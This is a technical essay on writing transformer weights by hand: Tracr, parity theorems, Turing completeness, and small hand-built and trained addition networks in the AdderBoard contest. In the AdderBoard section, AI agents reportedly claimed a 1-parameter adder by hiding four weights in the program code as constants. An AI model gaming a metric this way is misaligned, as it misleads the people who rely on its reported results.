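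There is less evidence for language models. *Nexus* (2026) introduces a training method that improves results on later tasks at the same pretraining loss. At one point in training a model with a billion weights, the method also reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 8.33 to 1.61. But it was designed to bring the solutions for different tasks closer together, and it is still unknown how much of the improvement comes from flatness.

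## Writing transformer weights by hand

The networks that Dinh and colleagues used as counterexamples about flatness can have as few as two weights, so their values are easy to choose by hand. A transformer has far more weights, but a person can still write an algorithm into one because each kind of layer does something simple. An attention layer selects positions and averages what they contain. A feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, computes thresholds and looks up values in tables. The vector at each position, called the residual stream, serves as working memory, and every layer adds its output to it. The person choosing the weights reserves some entries of the vector for each variable, and each layer reads some entries and writes to others.

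### A head that copies the previous token

Suppose the vector at each position contains two one-hot codes, which are lists with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. One gives the position and the other gives the token. To copy the previous token, choose the query weights so that the query at position i is β times the code for position i − 1, and the key weights so that the key at each position is its own position code. The score is then β for the previous position and 0 for every other one. If the head can attend to n positions, softmax gives the right one a weight of

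e^β / (e^β + n − 1).

The value weights pass on the token code, and the output weights write it into entries reserved for the previous token.

With β = 10, the right position gets a weight of 0.9996 among 10 tokens but only about 0.18 among 100,000. The rest is spread evenly over the wrong positions. If one word makes up a quarter of the text, its entry in the average is then at least 0.2, which is higher than the entry for a rare word that really is the previous token. To give the right position a weight of w, β has to be

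ln(n − 1) + ln(w/(1 − w)).

For w = 0.99, the required β is 6.8 with 10 tokens and 16.1 with 100,000, growing with the logarithm of the length. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) propose multiplying all scores by ln n. With this scaling, even β = 1 gives the right position more than half the weight at any length.

One-hot position codes also need 100,000 entries to represent 100,000 positions. Placing the positions around a circle takes only two coordinates each, which makes the network much narrower. The right position then scores β and its nearest neighbours score β·cos(2π/n). For n = 100,000 this cosine is about two billionths below 1, so β has to be about 5 billion for the right position to score 10 points more than its neighbours. The cosine rounds to 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the narrower network needs much more precise numbers.

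Feed-forward layers are easier to write. For whole numbers x, ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x − 3) is 1 if x is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. A lookup table with two one-hot inputs a and b needs one hidden unit for each pair of values, or K² units if each input has K possible values. The unit for the pair (i, j) computes ReLU(aᵢ + bⱼ − 1), which is 1 only if a has its i-th value and b has its j-th. Its output weights contain the table entry for that pair.

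### From a program to weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language that lets people write algorithms for transformers without handling matrices. Its elementwise operations, which change the value at each position separately, correspond to feed-forward layers. Its *select* operation compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. Its *aggregate* operation then averages the values at the marked positions. Together, *select* and *aggregate* correspond to an attention head. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

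Weiss and colleagues could read off from a program how many layers and heads it needs, but they did not produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that does. One of their examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. With the variables renamed, the program is:

```
hit = (tokens == "x")
earlier = select(indices, indices, <=)
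share = aggregate(earlier, hit)
```

Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program, in which *share* depends on *hit* and on the positions, and *hit* depends on the tokens.
2. It lists the values each variable can take. *Hit* is 0 or 1. For inputs of up to four tokens, *share* is 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately. The comparison with x becomes a feed-forward look-up, and the other two lines become an attention head whose score is 100 for marked pairs and 0 for the rest.
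4. It assigns these parts to layers. The head needs *hit*, but a transformer starts with an attention layer, so the first attention layer does nothing. The first feed-forward layer computes *hit*, the second attention layer computes *share*, and the last feed-forward layer does nothing.
5. It gives each variable its own entries in the residual stream. This model has 14 entries: 12 for the input (tokens, positions and a constant 1), one for *hit* and one for *share*.
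6. It fills in the weight matrices.

On the input x, a, c, x, the compiled model computes these values:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *hit* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *share* | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

When marked positions have a score of 100, the unmarked positions get practically no weight at any realistic input length. But softmax weights add to one, so the head's weight must go somewhere even when no position is marked. Tracr therefore puts a start token before the input and can give it a score of 50. The start token then gets almost no weight if any position is marked and almost all of it if none is.

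The start token also makes counting possible, which is otherwise awkward because attention only averages. If a head attends equally to the start token, which has the value 1, and to w marked positions, which have the value 0, the average is 1/(1 + w). A feed-forward layer can convert this to w.

Some RASP programs need rewriting before Tracr can compile them. For example, a RASP program can mark the pairs of positions that meet either of two conditions. But adding the scores for the two conditions gives 2 to pairs that meet both and 1 to pairs that meet only one, and a sharp softmax then puts almost no weight on the pairs with a score of 1.

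Tracr's look-up tables can become very large when a function has many inputs. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a language and compiler that use if-then rules instead, with one hidden unit per rule. Its program for SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, has more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of variable values but compiles to fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

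ALTA also allows loops. All layers of a compiled model have the same weights, so each added layer runs the program once more. Shaw and colleagues use this to compute the parity of a string of bits. Each position starts with its own bit, and the first position counts as finished. In every layer, the first unfinished position replaces its bit with the XOR of that bit and the one to its left, and then counts as finished too. The string 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1 after one layer and 1, 1, 0 after two. The last bit is 0, so the number of 1s in the original string is even. A string of N bits takes N − 1 layers.

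### Parity with a fixed number of layers

It is harder to determine whether a transformer can compute parity without adding layers for longer strings. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved one limit for hard attention and another for soft attention.

With hard attention, each head attends only to the position with the highest score. Hahn proved that one can always fix the values of a small share of the input bits so that they draw the heads' attention and the output depends on only a limited number of the other bits, however long the string is. A long enough string therefore has an unfixed bit that doesn't affect the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer gets one of the two strings wrong.

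Soft attention, the ordinary softmax kind, gives every position some weight. But if the scores stay within fixed limits, no position in a string of length n gets more weight than a constant divided by n. Changing one bit therefore changes the final output by at most a constant divided by n, even though it turns an odd string into an even one or the reverse. As strings get longer, the outputs for odd and even strings must converge, and the predicted probabilities approach 50%. The theorem limits how confident the answers can be but does not prove that any of them are wrong. Hahn explains that proving similarly strong limits on accuracy for soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

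Chiang and Cholak then wrote down weights for a two-layer soft-attention transformer that gives the right answer for strings of every length. It puts an extra token at position 0, and n counts this token too. The position code for position i contains i/n and a number that alternates between +1 and −1. If k is the number of 1s, the computation goes as follows:

1. The first attention layer gives all positions equal weight, which produces the averages k/n and 1/n.
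2. The first feed-forward layer computes (ReLU(k − i − 1) − 2·ReLU(k − i) + ReLU(k − i + 1))/n. This is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else, so it marks position k.
3. The second attention layer has two heads that average the mark. One gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even ones. The output is the first average minus the second, so it is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

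When n is even, the output is 2·tanh(c)/n² or its negative, where c sets how strongly the heads concentrate attention on their positions. With c = 1, the output for the string 011 (n = 4, k = 2) is −0.095, so the model gives a probability of 0.476 that the number of 1s is odd. With the same c, the probability for a string of 999 bits with an odd number of 1s is 0.5000004. This is on the correct side of one half, but rounding to half precision (16 bits) would make it exactly one half.

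The two papers are therefore consistent. The hand-built transformer uses soft attention, for which Hahn's theorem limits only confidence, and its confidence shrinks as the theorem requires. Chiang and Cholak also get around this limit with layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed spread and so can stretch even a tiny output to full size. This works only without the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Chiang and Cholak conclude that whether a network can recognize a language, whether it can do so confidently and whether it can learn to do so are separate questions.

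The impossibility result for hard attention also depends on the assumption that a head picks one position when several tie for the highest score. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) cites a proof that parity becomes possible if the head averages the tied positions and each position can attend in only one direction along the string.

### Simulating any computer

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a finite set of states and a head that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A class of networks is Turing complete if it can recognize exactly the sets of strings that Turing machines can. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proved that transformers are Turing complete by showing how to build one that simulates any given Turing machine.

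Their transformer produces one output vector for each step of the machine, containing the machine's state and the symbol under its head. To compute the next vector, a feed-forward look-up first finds the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. An attention layer then averages all moves so far (+1 for right, −1 for left), which gives the head's new position divided by the number of steps. Another attention layer finds the last step at which the head was in that position and copies the symbol it wrote there. The transformer can therefore reconstruct any symbol on the tape from the record of earlier steps, without storing the tape itself.

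The construction uses one layer to read the input and three to produce the output. For a machine with |Q| states and |Σ| symbols, the vectors have 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 entries, so a machine with two states and three symbols needs 27.

This theorem is compatible with Hahn's, even though a Turing machine can compute parity, because Hahn's transformers have to answer after one pass over the input, whereas those of Pérez and colleagues can produce any number of intermediate vectors first. Their proof also assumes position codes, numbers of unlimited precision, and hard attention that averages ties.

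Pérez and colleagues showed that their transformers lose Turing completeness without position codes or with fixed precision. Without position codes, the output depends only on the proportions of the symbols, so the strings *ab* and *aabb* get the same answer even though one has an odd number of a's and the other an even number. With fixed precision, there are only finitely many different position codes, which has the same effect as a larger alphabet and no codes.

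Later proofs changed some of these assumptions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) replaced hard attention with softmax for transformers that write out intermediate steps and use relative position codes, which depend on the distance between tokens. According to *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), fixed precision is enough if the context window, the stretch of text the model can attend to, grows with the memory the computation needs. But *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a fixed-precision transformer cannot be Turing complete. Both theorems can be true only if their definitions of the system differ. An earlier survey, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), found that different assumptions explain many seemingly contradictory results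 in this field.

### What the assumptions can hide

A construction proves that a function can be represented, but only by networks that meet all of its assumptions. Chiang and Cholak point out that a RASP program for parity is easy to write but does not prove that a transformer can compute parity. RASP's attention is uniform over the marked positions, which softmax only approximates, and its elementwise operations can be any function, including those that a feed-forward layer of fixed size cannot compute.

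A good check is to see what has to change when the input gets longer. The table compares four ways to compute parity.

| Method | Layers | What changes with length |
|---|---|---|
| Count the 1s and look up the answer (Shaw and colleagues) | 1 | More rules in the look-up |
| Pass a bit from left to right (Shaw and colleagues) | One fewer than the number of bits | More layers |
| Mark position k (Chiang and Cholak) | 2 | More precise numbers and a new position code |
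| Simulate a Turing machine (Pérez and colleagues) | 4 | More intermediate steps and more precise numbers |

The position code i/n depends on the input length n. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence but requires a third layer. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) presents a four-layer version that also works when each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, as in language models. Its position code includes i¹⁰, which is already over a million at position 4, while the largest half-precision number is 65,504. The theorem is correct, but a network that follows the construction literally could not run in half precision.

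A more serious problem arises if a construction may use a different transformer for each input length. The author could then give the transformer for length n an output bias that encodes whether the n-th computer program ever stops running. This family would compute something that no computer can, but only because its author put the answers into the weights. To prevent this, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) requires that a single program with very little memory be able to produce the weights for every length. Pérez and colleagues similarly required their position codes to be quick to compute.

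Another way to meet such objections is to run a construction on a real architecture. *Loom* (2026) describes a seven-layer transformer by Christos Tzamos that uses vectors of only 36 entries and executes programs in WebAssembly, a format for code that runs in web browsers. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists projects that compile a working processor into Qwen3.5-4B, an existing language model. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes writing exact circuits into pretrained models without gradient training. These models have normalization and finite-precision numbers, so the constructions cannot depend on omitting normalization or assuming unlimited precision.

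### Networks with a known answer

Compiled networks are also useful for testing interpretability tools, which are methods for finding out how a network works. A researcher can compare the tool's explanation with the program that was compiled, whereas a trained network comes with no right answer to look up. Lindner and colleagues report that Arthur Conmy and colleagues used Tracr this way to test a method that searches for circuits automatically.

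Compiled networks differ from trained ones in ways that make them easier to interpret. Each variable has its own entries in the residual stream, and attention is nearly all or nothing. Unlike language models, compiled networks also don't adjust the probabilities of many possible next words. A tool might succeed only because of these differences, so Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar". Failure is not fully conclusive either, because a tool might depend on properties that only trained networks have. The program also may not be the only correct explanation of the network, since Méloux and colleagues found more than one for small XOR networks.

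Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained only the compression matrix. The model that computes the fraction of x's worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. With 8 dimensions, it mostly gave separate directions to the variables needed for the task, dropped information about tokens other than x, and stored the positions in superposition.

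A compiled sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy after compression, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched the original, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The compiled model had represented each token's destination with a one-hot code, while the compressed model seemed to use a single number. The program therefore no longer exactly described how the network worked, even though training had adjusted only one matrix.

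*InterpBench* (2024) trains transformers to follow known circuits instead of compiling their weights. It contains 85 models trained to match Tracr programs and one trained on a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for the language model GPT-2. Because their weights come from gradient descent, they are more realistic than compiled models and so are better test cases for interpretability tools. But the training rewards the intended circuit, so they are not evidence that ordinary training would find the same circuits.

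## Comparing hand-written weights with what training finds

Hand-written weights show what a transformer can represent, but gradient descent may never find them. It may fail to solve the task, or it may find weights that solve it with a different algorithm. A contest that began in February 2026 allowed an unusually direct comparison because hand-written and trained networks had to pass the same test.

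### The AdderBoard contest

Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that gets at least 99% of ten-digit additions right. Claude Code's network had 6,080 parameters, and Codex's had 1,644. Papailiopoulos then opened the challenge to everyone as AdderBoard, with separate tables for trained and hand-coded networks. A trained entry may use any learning algorithm that would also work on other models and tasks. A hand-coded entry counts as a proof that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find its weights.

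Every entry must have at least one self-attention layer and produce the sum one digit at a time, and the program that runs it may not include steps specific to addition. The test consists of 10,000 random pairs and ten difficult ones. There are 10²⁰ possible pairs, so a perfect score shows with 95% confidence only that the network gets fewer than about 0.03% of random pairs wrong. For a hand-written network, one can also check the algorithm itself.

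The counts fell quickly. By the end of February there was a trained network with 311 parameters, and the leaderboard later listed one with 62. The hand-coded record fell from 36 parameters to 10. In March, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), a write-up that names the AI model Claude as co-author, reported a trained network with 57 parameters and a perfect score. Several contestants had earlier seen accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters. That threshold evidently depended on the architectures they had tried, since later networks learned the task with less than a tenth as many parameters.

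The smallest adder so far appears in *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026). In October, an AI agent given only the contest rules designed a 5-parameter network in eight minutes for $1.05. The network got all 10,010 test sums right.

### Carrying without computing a carry

The 36-parameter entry came from a contestant listed as alexlitz. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains the design, which never computes a carry as such. Both numbers have their most significant digit first, with zeros in front where necessary, and the network works in four steps:

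1. The first attention layer gives each position its place value. It uses ALiBi, a standard method that lowers an attention score in proportion to distance. With a slope of ln 10, the weight on a marker (the start token, the plus sign or the equals sign) falls tenfold with each position after it. The first digit after the marker therefore gets a weight ten times that of the second.
2. A feed-forward layer multiplies each digit by its place value.
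3. The second attention layer averages these products over all positions. The digits of the two inputs count as positive and the output digits already written count as negative, so the average is proportional to the part of the sum that remains to be written.
4. The network compares this remainder with d + ½ times the current place value, for each digit d, and outputs the digit that comes closest.

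To add 47 and 38, the network first writes a 0 for the hundreds digit, which leaves a remainder of 85. The candidates 7, 8 and 9 for the tens digit correspond to 75, 85 and 95, so the network picks 8. The tens digits of the inputs add up to only 7, but the weighted sum already includes the carry because the units add 15 to the 70 from the tens. At the units digit the remainder is 5, exactly halfway between 4.5 and 5.5, so the design needs a separate rule that rounds up.

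Ordinary softmax would spoil the powers of ten, because its weights have to add up to one. The design uses a variant with an extra 1 in the denominator and lowers the scores by 30. Since e⁻³⁰ is about 10⁻¹³, the denominator stays almost exactly 1 and the weights almost exactly proportional to powers of ten. One activation also has to hold an eleven-digit sum, but 32-bit numbers have only about seven digits of precision, so the network runs in 64-bit arithmetic. According to the post, a transformer probably couldn't feasibly learn this solution. The output scores are so large that training would probably be unstable, and hardly anyone trains in 64-bit precision.

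Training can find a rough version of the same idea in a different architecture. Ziming Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, replaced attention with short convolutions, which combine three neighbouring positions with fixed weights. Liu first worked out by hand that weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, plus a few ReLU units, should be nearly enough for addition. A trained network with 181 parameters learned weights in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100. Because it has no attention, the network would not qualify for AdderBoard.

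Liu's hand construction would probably not qualify either, even if convolutions were allowed. Liu expected 99.5% accuracy, because three positions are too few only when a carry passes through two positions in a row. That figure is right for single digits, but the contest scores whole sums, and about 3.5% of random ten-digit sums contain such a carry.

Networks that write the units digit first can use a simpler method. If the digits at the previous position were x and y and the network wrote z there, then x + y − z is 9 or 10 when that position produced a carry and 0 or −1 when it did not, so a single threshold can detect the carry. Ganesan's 5-parameter network also gets the carry only by reading its own earlier output.

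### Which gap?

Zarechnev calls the difference between hand-written and trained records the "discoverability gap" and puts it at a factor of 1.43, based on a trained network with 57 parameters and a hand-written one with 40. The factor depends heavily on the baseline.

| Hand-written baseline | Parameters | 57 divided by the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of Zarechnev's range | 40 | 1.4 |
| The powers-of-ten network | 36 | 1.6 |
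| Top of the AdderBoard table | 10 | 5.7 |
| Ganesan's network | 5 | 11.4 |

A working network shows only that the smallest network able to do the task is no larger than it is. Zarechnev describes 36 to 40 parameters as a "representational floor", but the 10-parameter entry showed that the floor was lower. The record for trained networks is likewise only an upper limit on the size of the smallest learnable network. The ratio between the hand-written and trained records therefore compares the progress of two groups of contestants, and it can change without any change in what gradient descent can do.

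The counts also depend on what qualifies as a parameter. According to the same post, the powers-of-ten design has 95 parameters if every nonzero number counts, and 36 if plain copying is not counted. The published code, *TinyAdder*, includes a version that generates some values with a built-in function and has 9 parameters if each distinct value counts once. AdderBoard counts repeated values once and excludes fixed position codes. A rival contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, has stricter rules that also count frozen parameters and most other stored numbers. Zarechnev's network has ten frozen numbers, so its count could rise to 67 under those rules.

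After Ganesan's system found the 5-parameter network, its agents reported a 1-parameter network. They had moved the other four weights into the program code as constants, and stricter counting brought the total back to 5.

Trained entries also contain hand-made structure. In Zarechnev's network, a formula with three learned numbers places the ten digits on an arc, and one set of ten weights is used for three purposes. Many of these constraints came from inspecting larger trained networks. In one, the two radii of an ellipse had come out nearly equal, so Zarechnev replaced the ellipse with a circle, which removed one parameter. The 57 parameters therefore come from both gradient descent and a long search over architectures by a person and an AI model.

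### The same network with different training

Success also depends on the training examples. A carry passes through a position only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens for one in ten random pairs. The chance of this happening at five given positions in a row is 1 in 100,000, so random examples rarely contain such a long carry.

Zarechnev first made 30% of the examples heavy in carries and removed these examples once accuracy was high. Accuracy then fell, the carry-heavy examples returned, and the cycle repeated. With this procedure, about one random seed in ten produced a 75-parameter network that could add. Zarechnev then started with 80% carry-heavy examples and reduced the share on a fixed schedule. All three seeds tried with a 74-parameter network succeeded.

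If the success rate were still 10%, the probability of three successes out of three would be only 0.1%, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But three successes show with 95% confidence only that the new rate is at least 37%. The *MicroAdder* repository lists a single successful seed for the 57-parameter network, which proves that training can reach such a network but gives little idea of how often it does.

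Networks with more room do not need such space-saving tricks, and they seem to learn the same method. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports training 46 small transformers, again with extra difficult examples. Of these, 29 exceeded 99.99% accuracy on numbers of up to 13 digits. The networks work from left to right and gradually narrow down whether a carry will arrive. A pair of digits that adds up to 10 or more always produces a carry and a pair that adds up to 8 or less never does, while for a sum of 9 it depends on the digits further right. All the accurate networks had the same basic circuit, although the heads that carried out each step varied. Replacing activations in four worked examples confirmed the mechanism.

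### Parity: easy to write, hard to learn

For parity, the difference between what a transformer can represent and what it learns is much larger. Chiang and Cholak's two-layer transformer is correct at every length, but transformers trained in the usual way consistently struggle with long strings, as *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) recounts.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. For the parity of 101 bits, the sensitivity is always 101. For majority, which is true when most of the bits are 1, a flip can change the output only when the counts of 0s and 1s differ by one, and the average sensitivity over all strings is about 8. They proved that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive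 function on long inputs must be at a very sharp minimum. In their experiments, the loss landscape became steeper for parity as the strings grew longer, but hardly changed for majority.

Chiang and Cholak's network illustrates why. On long strings, layer normalization has to magnify the network's tiny output enormously, which also magnifies any small error in the weights.

Hahn and Rofin's theorem covers every transformer that fits the function, so the rescaling objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against other claims about sharpness does not apply to it. The theorem describes minima rather than training runs, so the conclusion that training will miss those minima also relies on experiments. In a summary of their work, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) adds that the transformers that fit the function occupy only a small volume of the space of possible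 weights.

The difficulty of learning parity largely disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate steps. It can output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each new value depends on only two symbols, the previous value and the next bit, so no step is very sensitive. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that intermediate steps make the minima much less sharp. A hand-written network that computes parity without these steps does not show how hard it is for a transformer to learn to do the same.

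### Modular addition: an algorithm nobody wrote

Modular addition works like a clock face. With modulus 113, the sum starts again at 0 when it reaches 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Training finds a method quite different from the one a person would probably write by hand, which is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The handwritten method needs a single threshold.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out the algorithm of a one-layer transformer trained on this task. The network places each number k on a circle, at the coordinates cos(wk) and sin(wk), where w = 2πf/113 for some whole number f, the frequency. Addition then becomes rotation. The network combines the coordinates of a and b with the identity

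cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. It gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With f = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. If the network adds the scores for f = 14, the neighbours score well below the correct answer, and the best wrong answer scores about 1.9, compared with 2 for the correct one. Trained networks use several frequencies at once. The circles are not always easy to see. *Grokking on modular addition* reports that, in a set of replication runs, the circle did not appear in the top two principal components of the learned vectors.

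Researchers found this algorithm in trained weights before anyone had proposed it for transformers, and it is not the only one. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called it the Clock and described a second algorithm, the Pizza, which averages the points for a and b instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies in the direction halfway between the two points, which determines a + b, but its length is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. If the points are nearly opposite, the average is close to zero, so the network has to rely on other frequencies for that pair.

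The Clock and Pizza algorithms give the same answers, but only the Pizza's scores, and so its confidence, depend on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture, such as making the attention weights uniform, could switch a network from one algorithm to the other. A correct description of one trained network's mechanism could therefore easily be wrong for the next network.

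Circular representations also occur in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, where Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general addition module that works on numbers in this form. The arc in Zarechnev's adder is not evidence that training tends to produce circles, because the arc was built into the architecture.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Language models can learn a task from examples in their prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Researchers first wrote a mechanism for this by hand, then found that small trained networks matched it.

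Suppose the prompt contains n examples, each an input vector xᵢ with the answer yᵢ, and then a new input x. A linear model with weights w predicts w·x. If w starts at zero and the loss is half the mean squared error, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives w = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction becomes

(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

An attention layer without softmax computes the same sum, up to a constant factor that its output weights can supply, if the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ and the query is x. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.4, w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so both methods predict 6 for the input 3.

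Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) published this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They then trained single attention layers of this kind on many random regression tasks, and the layers' predictions closely matched those of one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs. The single-layer agreement is less surprising than it would be for a large model, because a single layer without softmax has few other ways to use the examples.

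In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) dispute the inference from these networks to language models. The small networks were trained only on prompts full of regression examples, while language models learn to predict ordinary text. Reordering the examples can also change a language model's answers, though it doesn't change the sum above. Gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time does depend on their order, so this point counts mainly against the version with a single combined step. Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning in a LLaMA model with actual gradient descent on the same examples, and found that the two changed the model's outputs in different ways. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis for real language models.

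### Theorems about what training reaches

A theorem can cover every training run of a certain kind, while experiments cover only the runs someone carried out. So far, though, the proofs require heavily simplified transformers.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, consider a teacher that, for each output position, averages K fixed input positions and multiplies the result by a matrix. Copying the previous position is the case K = 1. They prove that gradient descent brings a one-layer transformer's attention pattern and value matrix arbitrarily close to the teacher's. After T steps with learning rate η on sequences of length D, the loss exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to KD⁴/(ηT).

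The bound is two-sided, so training is this slow in their setting. The theorem also requires η to shrink at least as fast as D^(−5/2). At the largest learning rate it allows, doubling the sequence length multiplies the number of steps needed by about 90.

The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs, unlimited data and weights that start at zero. It also assumes that attention depends only on position, so the theorem doesn't cover a head that attends to a particular name. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues justify this simplification with an experiment. They trained a less restricted transformer, which learned to match the same kind of teacher, and the weights they later left out barely changed.

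They also trained a transformer on handwritten digits to imitate a layer of an image network. It recovered the attention pattern except in the rows for patches at the image's edge, which are mostly blank. Blank patches provide no training signal about where to attend, so the transformer could perform well on the data without learning the whole pattern.

In the second theorem, training goes beyond the algorithm that the researchers taught. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, study transformers that solve regression problems by writing out successive estimates of the weights. They first train the transformer to imitate gradient descent step by step, then train it on the true weights instead. It ends up close to the Heavy-Ball method, which adds to each step a multiple of the previous change,

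wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − α∇L(wₜ) + β(wₜ − wₜ₋₁),

and so usually converges faster. At no point does the training include an example of this method. A match between a trained network and a known construction may therefore be temporary, since a different training signal can move the network on to something better.

This proof also depends on strong conditions. The attention has no softmax, the starting weights have a special form, and one block of weights stays fixed at zero. For an error of at most ε, the number of dimensions must be at least on the order of exp(ln⁴(1/ε)), which, ignoring constants, is about 1.3 for ε = 0.5 and 1.6 trillion for ε = 0.1. Cai and Cao point out that ε = 0.5 is enough to show the faster convergence, and they present the parallel with language model training only as motivation.

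### Handcrafted and trained networks side by side

Hand-written networks can differ from trained ones even when both solve the same task with the same architecture. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, November 2026) compares small ReLU networks that determine which quadrant of the plane a point lies in. For each network, Bleher recorded groups of neurons in which suppressing some members together changes the activation of another.

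The handcrafted networks had at most 23 such groups per quadrant, none with more than three neurons. The trained networks had up to 365, some with five neurons. Networks with random weights had about as many as the trained ones, so the handcrafted networks are the unusual ones. For one of the two architectures, five of the twelve results from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's result for the same quadrant. The larger groups therefore may not be the distributed representations that training is supposed to produce. Bleher concludes that the size of this structure does not show that a network learned it.

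The handcrafted networks are also more symmetrical. In the simplest one, the four quadrants have the same structure and differ only in which neurons are involved, but the trained network with the same architecture has 24, 220, 132 and 38 groups for the four quadrants. Bleher's method worked better on the handcrafted networks. When inputs mixed two neighbouring quadrants, it identified the right two for every mixture in those networks, but for only three of the four mixtures in the trained ones.

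## Judging what a counterexample refutes when the claim is about typical cases

Hand-designed networks may be unusual, as Bleher's quadrant networks were. An unusual network can still refute a claim about every network. But most claims about deep learning concern what usually happens, and an unusual exception may not refute them.

### Reading a counterexample

A reader can work out what a counterexample refutes in four steps:

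1. Write out the claim with its quantifiers in order, and check that the example belongs to the class it covers.
2. If the claim covers every case, it is false. What remains is to find the assumption that the example violates and the true claim that is left.
3. If the claim is about typical cases, ask how common such exceptions are in the range it covers. Only common exceptions make it false.
4. If exceptions are rare, or nobody has counted them, look at the reason given for the claim. The example may show that the reason is wrong even if the claim is right.

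Suppose someone claims that networks typically do X because they have property R. A network that has R but fails to do X shows that R is not sufficient. Furman and colleagues' tree tensor networks, for example, have benign loss surfaces but can still be hard to train. A network that does X without R shows that R is not necessary, as Dinh and colleagues' rescaled networks did for flatness and generalization. Similarly, Nagarajan and Kolter's classifiers generalize even though two-sided uniform convergence cannot explain why. These examples show that the proposed reason cannot be the whole explanation, but they do not change how often networks train successfully or generalize.

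### What "typically" leaves open

Philosophers and linguists call sentences such as "ducks lay eggs" generics. This one is true, although only adult females lay eggs, so most ducks do not. "Ducks are female" sounds false, even though every duck that lays eggs is female. The truth of a generic therefore cannot depend simply on the proportion of cases that fit it. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie's best-known example is "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which people accept even though about 99% of mosquitoes do not carry it.

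"Neural networks find flat minima" has the same grammar. One network that finds a sharp minimum does not refute it, and a thousand might not either, if the speaker only means that flat minima are characteristic of neural networks. The sentence is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how often networks find flat minima.

Whether a claim about what typically happens is true depends on the range of cases it covers. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, gradient descent rarely ended in a bad local minimum when teacher and student had six units each, but nearly always did when they had twenty each. The claim that gradient descent typically avoids bad minima therefore holds for the smaller networks but not for the larger ones.

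The distribution of data matters just as much. Networks trained on photographs typically generalize if the labels describe what is in the photographs, but not if every labelling is equally likely. One testable claim would be that at least 90% of networks with a given architecture exceed 80% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained by a given procedure from random starting weights.

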